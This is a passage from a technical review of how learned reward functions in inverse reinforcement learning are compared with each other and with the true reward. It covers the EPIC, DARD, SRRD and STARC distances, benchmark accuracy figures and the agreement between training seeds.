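| Rollouts of a random policy | 0.017 |
| Rollouts of an expert | 0.00005 |
| Rollouts that switch between the two | 0.397 |

The random policy seldom reaches the spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The mixture reaches it more often because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it away from the goal. Under random rollouts, Mirage looked more accurate than a reward fitted directly to true reward values. That fitted reward had a distance of 0.036 and produced near-expert policies. The estimate for Mirage was also unstable, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.035, because it depended on a few visits.

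Mirage is consistent with the regret bound. A policy trained on it mostly makes transitions that almost never occur in random rollouts, so K is very large and the bound allows a large loss.

Other badly chosen distributions make the distance too large instead. The directly fitted reward's distance from the true reward was between 0.026 and 0.036 under the three distributions in the table, but 0.705 when random rollouts were confined to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The true reward hardly varies within such a square, so small errors dominate the correlation. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers plausible transitions broadly and gives little weight to impossible ones.

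The coverage distribution also determines how much ambiguity counts as disagreement between runs. Two rewards that differ only in states the demonstrator avoids are close together when compared on the demonstrator's own transitions, but far apart on broader coverage. A distance between runs therefore means little without a description of its coverage distribution, and comparing distances computed on different distributions can be misleading.

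### Shaping that EPIC leaves behind

EPIC's proof that shaping cancels assumes that the reward function receives the next state. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that equivalence up to shaping is only possible for reward functions that do. Many AIRL reward networks receive only the state and the action. As the previous section showed, such a network can still absorb shaping by storing the potential of the state that the action normally leads to.

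EPIC cannot remove all of this. To compute M(s), it pairs each state and action with random next states. A network that receives the next state would return a different shaping term for each, and the average over them would be −Φ(s) plus the same constant for every s. A state-action network returns the same number whatever next state EPIC proposes. Its M(s) therefore contains −Φ(s) plus γΦ̄(s), where Φ̄(s) is the average potential one random action away from s. In a deterministic environment, the canonical reward for a possible transition is left with an extra term:

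γ[γΦ̄(s′) − Φ̄(s)] + a constant

This is shaping again, with a smoothed potential Φ̄. It vanished in the two-state example only because a random action from either state leads to x or y with equal probability, which makes Φ̄ constant.

In the corridor it does not vanish. Consider the true reward and the version shaped with Φ = 0, 1, 2 and 3, both stored as functions of state and action. If the robot stays put when it runs into an end wall, Φ̄ is 1/3, 1, 2 and 8/3 in the four cells. With equal weight on the twelve state-action pairs, the raw correlation between the two rewards is 0.27. EPIC raises it to 0.68, which still leaves a distance of 0.40 between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. If the reward functions also took the next state as an input, the distance would be 0.

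Including impossible transitions in the coverage can inflate the distance. In the two-state example, the distance rises from 0 to 0.90 when the coverage is spread evenly over all eight combinations of state, action and next state, four of which can never occur.

EPIC distances between runs with state-action networks can therefore overstate how much the learned rewards differ. This is less of a problem for state-only networks, because in most environments they cannot represent the shaping.

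### What other measures ignore

Each alternative to EPIC treats a different set of changes as harmless:

| Measure | What it compares | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Pearson correlation | rewards of single transitions | scale, added constants |
| Raw Spearman correlation | ranks of single transitions | any change that preserves the ranking |
| Episode return correlation (ERC) | total rewards of whole episodes | scale, constants; shaping only if the starting state is fixed |
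| Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) | one reward with the closest equivalent of the other | scale, shaping |
| Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) | rewards adjusted with the help of a model of the environment | scale, shaping, most impossible transitions |
| Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) | canonical rewards estimated from few transitions | scale, shaping |
| Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) | canonical rewards for one specific environment | scale, shaping, anything that leaves each action's expected reward unchanged |

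Shaping affects the raw correlations, though a good measure would ignore it. For the two columns of the two-state example, the Spearman correlation is −0.45, hardly better than Pearson's −0.56. Spearman correlation can also miss changes that affect which option is best. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can collect either 2 and then 2, or 1 and then 4. The second option is better, 4.6 against 3.8. If the reward of 4 drops to 2.5, the first option becomes better, but the Spearman correlation between the old and new rewards is still 1 because the ranking of the individual rewards stays the same.

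ERC takes little computation, since it only needs the total reward of each recorded episode under both rewards. On a long episode, shaping changes the total by −Φ(s₀), which doesn't affect the ERC distance if every episode starts in the same state s₀. If the starting state varies, shaping can move the distance anywhere between 0 and 1. In the task of accelerating along a line, Gleave and colleagues compared a sparse reward with an equivalent shaped one. The EPIC distance was below 0.001, and the ERC distance was 0.56. ERC had an advantage on the simulated hopping robot, where the ERC distance between running and backflipping was smaller when both went in the same direction, while the EPIC distance was about 0.71 in every case.

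NPEC is a more natural measure, the smallest distance between the two classes divided by the distance from an all-zero reward. Finding the closest equivalent requires fitting a scale and a neural-network potential by gradient descent, which adds its own optimization noise. The same pair of equivalent rewards received an NPEC distance of 0.58, and some estimates in the maze exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1. This noise makes NPEC a poor choice for deciding whether two training runs differ.

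### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC pairs states at random to compute its averages, so it evaluates rewards on transitions such as a household robot jumping across a room in one step. This makes it suitable for comparing rewards under arbitrary changes in the dynamics. But Wulfe and colleagues object that a learned reward is unreliable on transitions unlike those in its training data. This is a particular problem when comparing runs. If the reward network receives the next state, no demonstration or rollout constrains its output for such a jump, and the output depends largely on the initial weights. EPIC may then measure a difference between two runs even if their rewards match on every transition the robot can make.

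DARD draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels. Only the third average can include impossible transitions, because S″ may not be reachable from S′, though the two states are usually close together. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did in simulated multi-agent navigation and robot-arm tasks.

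Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise the third term more strongly in *STARC*. Their counterexample has three states in a cycle, and every action moves the agent to the next one. Two rewards that are zero on all possible transitions but differ on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance, although every behaviour earns the same reward under both. They also note that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

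A different problem arises when the rewards are known only for recorded transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid of 100 cells. It has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. If EPIC's averages include only recorded transitions, the next states in M(s) differ from one state to another, so their average potential varies with s and shaping no longer cancels.

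SRRD adds further averages to the canonicalization to compensate for these gaps. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested it on problems ranging from small grids to the strategy game StarCraft II. In one experiment they used the distances to classify rewards learned by IRL according to the agent whose behaviour they were learned from. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were more similar, and rewards from different agents less similar, than under the older measures. If anyone can evaluate a neural network reward on any input, unreliable values are a bigger problem than missing ones, so SRRD matters most when only a log of rewards is available.

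### Bounding regret from both sides

Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of distances, STARC, that depend on the environment. One member first replaces each reward with

C(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is now the actual next state, and V(s) is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping cancels, even if a state-action network has learned it as part of its reward. In the corridor, the distance between the two equivalent rewards falls from 0.40 under EPIC to 0. Averaging over S′ also removes differences in reward between an action's possible outcomes when those differences leave the action's expected reward unchanged. The remaining steps scale the rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them.

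Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for this family. They consider an agent that switches from one policy to another with at least as high a return under reward B, and ask how much return it can lose under reward A, as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns under A. The largest such loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance between A and B (*soundness*), and at least another constant times that distance (*completeness*). A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The constants depend on the environment and on the member of the family, so the theorem doesn't give a universal threshold for a "small" distance.

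They also prove that EPIC, and any similar measure that removes only scale and shaping, is not sound. Both this result and EPIC's regret bound are correct, although they seem to contradict each other. An example in the two-state environment shows how both can hold. Reward A gives 1 for any action that leads to y and −1 for any action that leads to x, and reward B gives the opposite, so the best policy for either reward is the worst for the other. We then add to both rewards the same large term, which no agent will ever receive: on the four impossible transitions, 100 for staying and −100 for switching.

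With equal weight on all eight combinations, the large term dominates the correlation, which rises to 0.9996. The EPIC distance is 0.014, but following the wrong policy loses 20, the full range from 10 to −10. EPIC's bound still holds because it scales with the size of the reward, which is now 70.7. With K = 8, the bound is 16 × 8 × 70.7 × 0.014 × 10, or about 1,280. If the added term grows from 100 to 1,000, the distance shrinks to 0.0014, but the reward becomes ten times larger, so the bound stays at about 1,280. A tiny EPIC distance therefore guarantees a small loss relative to the size of the reward function, but not relative to what the agent can gain or lose.

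If the coverage distribution contains only the four possible transitions, the EPIC distance in this example is 1, which is the correct value. Sensible coverage therefore prevents this failure. It does not help where outcomes are random, because two possible outcomes of the same action can then differ by a large shared term.

STARC has a moderate advantage in practice. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and correlated each distance with the regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance described above. The choice of norm, the formula that measures the size of a reward, could matter much more than the canonicalization. With one unfavourable combination of norms, the correlation for EPIC's canonical rewards fell to 0.052.

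STARC also needs an estimate of V for every reward, which in a large environment means training another neural network. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider this at odds with the purpose of a direct comparison, which is to avoid repeated training. However, V is estimated for a fixed policy, so this training doesn't require finding a good policy. It may be worthwhile for state-action networks, where EPIC can fail to remove shaping.

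### Setting a chance level

A distance of 0.6 between two runs is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart unrelated rewards would be. In theory, unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and an EPIC distance of 0.71. Individual pairs scatter around this value, and they scatter less when the canonical rewards contain more independent numbers. The two-state example has only two such numbers, one preference for each state. If both come from the same normal distribution, about 13% of random pairs are less than 0.2 apart. With 100 independent numbers, about 95% of random pairs are between 0.63 and 0.77 apart.

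For a neural network, this effective number is unknown. It can be small even if the network has thousands of weights, because neighbouring states tend to receive similar rewards. The safest way to find the chance level is to simulate it by creating a few hundred reward networks with the same design and inputs as the trained ones, leaving them at their random initial weights, and computing the distances between them on the same coverage distribution. If 5% of the untrained pairs are closer than 0.55, a distance of 0.6 between two trained runs is no evidence that they learned anything in common.

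Comparison with untrained networks is a weak test, however, because training on almost any demonstrations may teach a network to give higher rewards in commonly visited states. A stricter test uses rewards trained on a different demonstrator or task in the same environment. Rewards from runs on the same demonstrations should agree with each other more than with these other rewards, and the agent-classification experiment with SRRD tested for this pattern.

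The lower end of the scale also needs checking, because estimation error can make equivalent rewards look different. In the maze, the estimated EPIC distance from the true reward to itself was at most 0.00006, which is negligible. STARC estimates were much noisier in an experiment with a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. After conversion to EPIC's scale from 0 to 1, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.45 for an equivalent shaped version, 0.63 for a reward with a second, less important target, and 0.69 for a single randomly generated reward. The shaped version's distance should have been 0. The usable part of the scale therefore ran from 0.45 to about 0.69, and the reward with two targets was three quarters of the way along it.

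## How close do learned rewards come to the true reward?

On a benchmark, researchers know the true reward because they used it to produce the demonstrations, so they can compare a learned reward with it. Few papers do this, and their results range from correlations of 0.99 to rewards that are further from the true reward than an unrelated reward is. Differences between the learning methods explain part of this range, but much of it depends on what the researchers compared and which data they used for the comparison.

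### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind when they introduced the EPIC distance. They used PointMaze, the maze from Fu and colleagues' transfer experiment and the Mirage example. They learned two rewards with AIRL, one with a state-only network and one with a state-action network, each from 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. For contrast, they trained one network by regression on true reward values and another on preferences between pairs of short trajectories. A program used the true reward to decide which trajectory in each pair was better.

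They then tested each reward by *retraining*, which means freezing the reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward on three coverage distributions and the mean return of nine retrained policies.

| Reward | Distance, random rollouts | Distance, expert rollouts | Distance, mixed rollouts | Return after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
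| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |

An unrelated reward would be at a distance of about 0.71 from the true reward. Under random rollouts, the state-only reward was closer than that, at a distance equivalent to a correlation of 0.35. The state-action reward was farther away, with an equivalent correlation of −0.20, and on the expert's transitions its correlation was −0.73. All four reward networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, so network size doesn't explain the gap between AIRL and the other methods. Their training data probably explains some of it, because the regression and preference methods used data about the true reward, while AIRL used only behaviour.

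EPIC cannot remove all the shaping from a state-action network, so it may overstate that reward's error. But leftover shaping would not change the best policy in the maze where AIRL learned the reward, and the retrained policies failed even there. They failed consistently, with a 95% interval for the mean return of −31.7 to −29.9 for the state-action reward and an interval whose ends both rounded to −27.3 for the state-only reward. If bad luck in reinforcement learning had caused the failures, some of the nine policies should have done much better than others.

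The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 for the state-only version and −5.1 for the state-action one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions these policies made but not on those a new policy makes while learning. The distances under expert rollouts fit this explanation poorly, since a successful policy should make similar transitions to the expert. The forgetting that Fu and colleagues described may also have contributed.

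The state-only result also conflicts with Fu and colleagues' finding in this maze. After Fu and colleagues moved the wall, new policies trained on their state-only reward reached the goal. In Gleave and colleagues' version of that test, the return was −22.7, compared with −6.6 for the true reward. Gleave and colleagues used an open-source implementation of AIRL with its default settings, except for a longer training time. The implementation, the settings or the choice of seed may explain the difference.

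### One AIRL run out of five

Gleave and colleagues report in the appendix that, because of AIRL's "high variance", they trained it with five seeds and kept only the reward from the run with the highest return under the true reward. They acknowledge that this selection favours AIRL, and note that AIRL still performed worse than the other methods. They needed only one reward per method because they were testing distance measures.

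This procedure discards most of the evidence about how much runs differ. The distance of 0.572 is for the one selected run, and the paper gives no distances for the other four. The selected run may not have had the most accurate reward, because a high return is weak evidence of an accurate reward.

The confidence intervals don't measure variation between training runs, because they cover only the sampling error for a fixed reward. For the state-only reward under random rollouts, the 95% interval is 0.570 to 0.574, but another AIRL run could have had a distance of 0.3 or 0.8 without contradicting it.

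The distances for AIRL's rewards could also have been different if training had stopped at another time. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance repeatedly during training and found that AIRL's rewards improved more slowly and less steadily than the others. The ranking of the two AIRL rewards also depends on the coverage distribution. On rollouts of a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal, the state-action reward was closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.669 against 0.710 for the other.

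### Distances on simulated robots

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) reports EPIC distances between learned and true rewards across five seeds. The datasets mix several kinds of behaviour, such as running forwards, running backwards and balancing. The program groups similar trajectories, then learns a separate reward for each group using either AIRL or GAIL. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the distances.

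| Simulated robot | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher (arm that pushes a cylinder) | 0.336 ± 0.108 | 0.494 ± 0.088 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.441 ± 0.048 | 0.375 ± 0.067 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopper) | 0.564 ± 0.169 | 0.716 ± 0.145 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 0.613 ± 0.090 | 0.576 ± 0.092 |
| Reacher (arm that reaches for a target) | 0.711 ± 0.027 | 0.776 ± 0.032 |

The best of these rewards are much closer to the true reward than AIRL's were in PointMaze under random rollouts, though the tasks and coverage distributions differ. AIRL's mean distance from the true reward on Pusher corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. The program sorted every trajectory into the correct group on Pusher, Hopper and HalfCheetah, so sorting mistakes cannot explain the remaining error on those tasks. They may have contributed to the error on Walker2d, where the grouping was imperfect.

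The standard deviations show that accuracy can vary a great deal. On Hopper, one standard deviation either side of AIRL's mean covers distances from 0.40 to 0.73, or correlations from 0.69 down to slightly below zero. This range probably reflects more than variation between seeds, because each seed produced rewards for several kinds of behaviour, and some kinds may be harder to learn from than others. Separating these two sources of variation would require the distances for each behaviour and seed.

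In Reacher, a learned reward can be far from the true reward because of what the demonstrations leave out. The two-jointed arm can reach the same target with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target, but the program put the two elbow positions into separate groups. A reward learned from one group tends to penalize the other position, because the group's demonstrations include no examples of that position succeeding. Longer training on the same group could not have corrected this error. When Mone and colleagues combined the two AIRL rewards for each target by taking the higher value for every transition, the mean distance from the true reward fell from 0.711 to 0.537.

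On HalfCheetah, GAIL's reward was closer to the true reward than AIRL's, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006). This is surprising because a fully trained GAIL discriminator should output one half everywhere and therefore contain no reward. These discriminators may not have fully converged, and may still have given higher values to transitions that resembled the demonstrations. If the demonstrator runs fast and the true reward increases with speed, the output of a discriminator that only detects fast running will correlate with the true reward.

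### Correlations for nine methods

The broadest recent comparison, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers nine methods on six tasks. It appears in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, which introduces a method called LFIRL. The tasks are navigating three mazes of increasing size, operating a robot arm in a kitchen, turning a pen with a robot hand, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between each learned reward and the true reward on the same state-action samples and averaged the correlations over five runs.

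| Method | Mean Pearson | Mean Spearman | Pearson, lowest to highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.67 to 0.84 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.83 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| ValueDICE | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| CLARE | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.34 to 0.65 |
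| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.53 |

Six of the nine methods, including AIRL and IQ-Learn, had their lowest Pearson correlation on the kitchen task, which also had only 19 demonstrations, compared with 2,000 for each maze and 200 for each of the other two tasks. DIFO and DRAIL, which build on GAIL, did about as well as AIRL, as GAIL itself did on some of Mone and colleagues' robots.

The paper doesn't report how much these correlations vary between runs. AIRL's mean of 0.65 in the smallest maze could come from five runs at 0.65, in which case a user could rely on any single run. It could also come from three runs at 0.95 and two at 0.20, and then the choice of seed would matter more than the choice of method.

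Chen and colleagues do report a spread for a different test, which measured how often each learned reward correctly separated good trajectories from bad ones. Guessing would be right half the time. The reward from Offline ML-IRL, which learns from recorded data without acting in the environment, was right 66% of the time on the pen task, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points over five runs. On the block-pushing task it was right only 43% of the time, even though it correlated moderately with the true reward on single steps (Pearson correlation 0.45).

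### Why a raw correlation of 0.67 can be a perfect result

The correlations in the table are raw, so harmless shaping lowers them. LFIRL is an example of how this happens. It starts from a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise. The network learns from the demonstrations which direction to adjust an action in to make it more like the demonstrator's. Under the maximum-entropy model with a uniform reference policy, Q(s,a) also increases in that direction. LFIRL therefore fits a Q function with the right slope, estimates V from it, and calculates the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

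The slope shows how Q changes with the action, but not how high Q is in each state. This leaves one unknown number per state, just as the arbitrary function v(s) does in Cao and colleagues' formula. LFIRL chooses these numbers by penalizing large squared rewards over the available data and setting the value of terminal states to zero. Neither rule depends on the true reward, so the learned reward may be a different member of the true reward's equivalence class.

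The two-state example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, −2.30 in x and 0.14 in y. Among all the rewards that explain the demonstrator's policy exactly, the one with the smallest sum of squares is:

| State and action | True reward | Smallest equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| x, switch | −2.30 | 0.06 |
| x, stay | −2.30 | −1.15 |
| y, stay | 0.14 | 1.15 |
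| y, switch | 0.14 | −0.06 |

The raw correlation between the two columns is 0.67, even though they imply the same behaviour in this environment and their EPIC distance is 0. LFIRL's mean of 0.77 could therefore reflect real errors, harmless shaping or both. The same is true of the other methods, so the ranking in Chen and colleagues' comparison depends partly on which method's convention best fits the benchmark's rewards. Measuring the EPIC or STARC distance on the same samples would have removed much of this uncertainty.

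A high correlation doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. Chen and colleagues trained new policies on LFIRL's rewards, and the policies reached the goal 98% of the time in the smallest maze but only 31% of the time in the largest, even though the Pearson correlations were almost the same (0.83 and 0.84). A larger maze is harder to learn even with a perfect reward, which may account for some of the difference. Small errors in a few places, such as a false peak at a dead end, may also do more damage when the route is long.

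### Why IQ-Learn scored 0.99 in one paper and 0.53 in another

IQ-Learn trains a single network for Q and calculates the reward from it, so it needs no separate reward network or discriminator. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *IQ-Learn* and reported a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between its learned reward and the true reward on Hopper. In Chen and colleagues' comparison five years later, its mean correlation was 0.53, the second lowest of the nine methods.

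Chen and colleagues compared rewards for individual state-action pairs, while Garg and colleagues compared total rewards for whole episodes. Totals can correlate strongly even when individual rewards do not, especially on a task like Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls.

If the true reward averaged 3 per step, the learned reward averaged 1, and both fluctuated independently with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation over single steps would be zero. But across episodes that varied in length from 100 to 1,000 steps, the correlation between their totals would be above 0.99, because both totals would depend mainly on how long the robot stayed upright. A correlation of 0.99 between totals is therefore weak evidence that IQ-Learn's reward was good on Hopper, though this doesn't prove that it was poor.

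Garg and colleagues' results on other tasks fit this explanation fairly well:

| Task | Correlation | Does the length of an episode vary? |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 | yes, it ends when the pole falls |
| Hopper | 0.99 | yes, it ends when the robot falls |
| LunarLander | 0.92 | yes, it ends on landing or crashing |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 | no |
| Pong | 0.67 | yes, but a longer game isn't necessarily a better one |

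CartPole gives the same reward for every step until the pole falls, so a correlation over single steps would be undefined. The correlation of 0.86 on HalfCheetah, where episode length cannot raise it, is more impressive than the 0.99 on Hopper. Two older methods also scored well on Hopper, GAIL with 0.90 and SQIL with 0.72. SQIL trains its policy with a fixed reward of 1 for the demonstrator's transitions and 0 for all others, so it doesn't try to infer a reward.

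Differences in the tasks and samples used by the two papers may add to the gap. If half the samples come from an expert and half from a random policy, a learned reward can reach a fairly high correlation just by scoring the expert's samples higher. If all the samples come from an expert, it has to correctly rank good actions that differ only slightly. Chen and colleagues don't specify where their samples came from.

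Results also depend on who runs a method. Garg and colleagues tuned IQ-Learn themselves, whereas Chen and colleagues ran it as one of eight baselines. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same budget of environment steps and the same demonstrations, but they list hyperparameters only for LFIRL, so readers can't tell how carefully they tuned the others. This is a common problem in machine learning, and the conflicting results for state-only AIRL in PointMaze may be another example.

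In *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, Li, Huang and Su (2025) combine IQ-Learn's objective with a learned model of the environment, which lets the agent plan ahead. They also report a positive correlation between their learned rewards and the true ones. A positive correlation alone is a modest result, since even SQIL's fixed labels led to one on Hopper.

IQ-Learn penalizes large squared rewards on the demonstrator's transitions. Garg and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, an idealized version of the problem has exactly one solution. Two runs that both reached it would return the same reward, but that reward need not be the true one, because many others explain the demonstrations equally well.

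### What accuracy implies about agreement between runs

Two learned rewards can be equally accurate and still differ greatly from each other, unless both are very accurate. The correlation between two rewards behaves like the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so a reward that correlates at 0.66 with the true reward is at 49° to it. Two such rewards may point in the same direction or lie on opposite sides of the true reward, 97° apart, so their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.13 to 1. If both correlate at 0.99 with the true reward, each is only 8° from it, so the two are at most 16° apart and must correlate with each other at 0.96 or more.

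In general, if two rewards have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the truth, their correlation with each other lies between

ρ₁ρ₂ − √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)) and ρ₁ρ₂ + √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

All three correlations must use the same samples. The formula works for either raw or canonical rewards, but not a mix of the two.

The lower limit rises when there are more than two runs, because three or more arrows can't all point directly away from one another. The next table assumes every run has the same correlation with the truth. The upper limit is 1 in every row.

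| Correlation of each run with the truth | Between-run correlation if errors are unrelated | Lowest possible for two runs | Lowest possible average over all pairs of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.28 | −0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.66 | 0.44 | −0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The rows for 0.53, 0.66 and 0.77 match the means of IQ-Learn, AIRL and LFIRL in Chen and colleagues' comparison. They are only illustrations, because those means cover several tasks and individual runs may have been better or worse. At these levels of accuracy, runs could agree almost perfectly or hardly at all. For IQ-Learn on Hopper, the agreement guaranteed in the 0.99 row would apply only to episode totals, because Garg and colleagues' figure is for totals. Two runs could match closely on totals and still assign unrelated rewards to individual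 steps.

The second column helps interpret agreement between runs. If runs with an accuracy of 0.66 correlate with each other at about 0.44, their errors are unrelated. If they correlate at 0.9, they share most of their error, which must come from something the runs have in common, such as the demonstrations, the network design or the rule that selects one reward from the equivalence class. Adding more seeds would not reveal this shared error, because every run would repeat it.

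If two learned rewards are at different distances from the true reward, the triangle inequality implies that they are at least the difference between those distances apart. For example, if two AIRL runs on the same Hopper behaviour had EPIC distances of 0.40 and 0.73 from the true reward, one standard deviation below and above Mone and colleagues' mean, the EPIC distance between their rewards would be at least 0.33.

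## How closely do rewards from repeated runs agree with each other?

Agreement between runs can be measured without a true reward, by training twice on the same demonstrations and comparing the two learned rewards on a set of states and actions. Few researchers report such comparisons, because most repeat training only to average the policies' scores. The fullest measurements come from Kim and colleagues, who fitted a separate reward to each of their pedestrians and drivers and repeated the training with different seeds, giving dozens of replications of the same small experiment.

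### Three runs for each of 52 pedestrians

In the crossing task, a person sees a map from above and has 30 seconds to reach its top edge, crossing roads with moving cars on the way. The person earns points for moving forward and finishing early, and loses 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the car's colour. A collision also ends the attempt. The five actions are moving up, down, left or right, and doing nothing. The state is a list of 113 numbers that describe, among other things, the time left, the nearest crosswalks, and the position and speed of nearby cars.

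The 52 participants played 5,803 episodes, between 85 and 146 each. Kim and colleagues held out 8 of the 40 maps and trained on the rest. For each person, they trained standard AIRL and their variant, SC-AIRL (state-conditional AIRL), with three seeds. Both reward networks take the state and the action as input. SC-AIRL omits the shaping potential Φ and trains four policies, rather than one, on a shared reward. Each policy adds up the learned reward over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10) and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. A *router* network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each state, as a measure of how far ahead the person looks.

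Two design details may make the runs more alike than they would be in other setups. The reward networks have a hidden layer of only eight units. The program also adds a known reward at the end of each training episode, up to +100 for a successful crossing and down to −100 for a collision, so the policies in every run are trained partly on the same reward. However, the seed does not fix the order of the simulator's episodes, so even two runs with the same seed would differ slightly.

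### Correlations between seeds

To compare two runs for one person, Kim and colleagues took the states from that person's episodes, recorded both networks' rewards for all five actions in each state, and computed a single Pearson correlation across all states and actions. The median participant had 4,535 training states, or 22,675 pairs of rewards, and 362 states on the held-out maps. The table shows the results after averaging the correlations for each person's three pairs of seeds.

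| Method and states | Mean correlation | Standard deviation across people | Lowest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, training | 0.847 | 0.024 | 0.795 |
| Standard AIRL, held-out | 0.837 | 0.028 | 0.760 |
| SC-AIRL, training | 0.798 | 0.031 | 0.739 |
| SC-AIRL, held-out | 0.772 | 0.040 | 0.665 |

One way to interpret these figures is to treat each learned reward as the sum of a part common to every run of the method and a part specific to that run. If the run-specific parts are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between runs equals the common part's share of the variance. Under these assumptions, the run-specific part accounts for about 15% of the variance in a standard AIRL reward on the training states, and about 20% in an SC-AIRL reward.

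The part of the learned reward that runs agree on may still be wrong. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, and if two equally accurate runs learn rewards that correlate at 0.85 with each other, each one's correlation with the true reward could be anything up to 0.96. Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward as a description of a person's values within a single environment and do not claim that it is the true reward.

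Three seeds give limited evidence about any one participant, but the averages rest on 156 runs per method. The average correlation hardly depends on which two seeds are compared, ranging from 0.843 to 0.850 for standard AIRL on the training states. A run that returned an unrelated reward would have had correlations close to zero with the same person's other two runs, but the lowest correlation for any person and pair of seeds on the training states was 0.735 for standard AIRL and 0.712 for SC-AIRL. None of the 156 runs per method failed this way, so the rate of such failures on this task is probably below 2%.

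The small drop on held-out states is encouraging, but those states are only mildly novel. They come from new maps in the same simulator, and the participants visited them. The comparison includes actions that people did not take but omits situations that they avoided, where the demonstrations provide the least information about the reward.

### Changing the seed or changing the method

Kim and colleagues also refitted the data of 47 people who drove on a simulated highway. The state consists of 11 numbers, such as the driver's speed and the gaps to other cars, and the driver can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. They compared the rewards on 2,000 sampled states per driver, without separating training from held-out states. The next table compares the effect of a new seed with the effects of changing the method.

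| Difference between the two runs | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, standard AIRL | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| New seed, SC-AIRL | 0.798 | 0.873 |
| New seed, AIRL without Φ | not measured on these runs | 0.854 |
| Standard AIRL replaced by SC-AIRL | 0.751 | 0.857 |
| Φ removed from standard AIRL | 0.807 | 0.885 |
| Different planning depths in SC-AIRL | 0.84 | not measured |

Standard AIRL's rewards agreed more closely between seeds on the crossing task, while SC-AIRL's agreed more closely on the highway task. The highway results also varied more from person to person. For standard AIRL, the standard deviation across drivers was 0.085, and one driver's two rewards correlated at only 0.415, so a single run for that driver is a poor guide to the reward another run would learn.

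The correlation between methods has to be judged against the correlation between seeds, because rewards from two methods cannot be expected to agree more closely than rewards from repeated runs of the same method. If the part of the reward that stays the same across seeds were identical for standard AIRL and SC-AIRL, their rewards on the crossing task would correlate at about √(0.847 × 0.798) = 0.82. The observed correlation of 0.75 implies a correlation of about 0.91 between these stable parts, so the choice of method makes a real but modest difference. On the highway task, the expected correlation is √(0.873 × 0.833) = 0.85 and the observed correlation is 0.86, so changing the method had no detectable effect beyond that of changing the seed.

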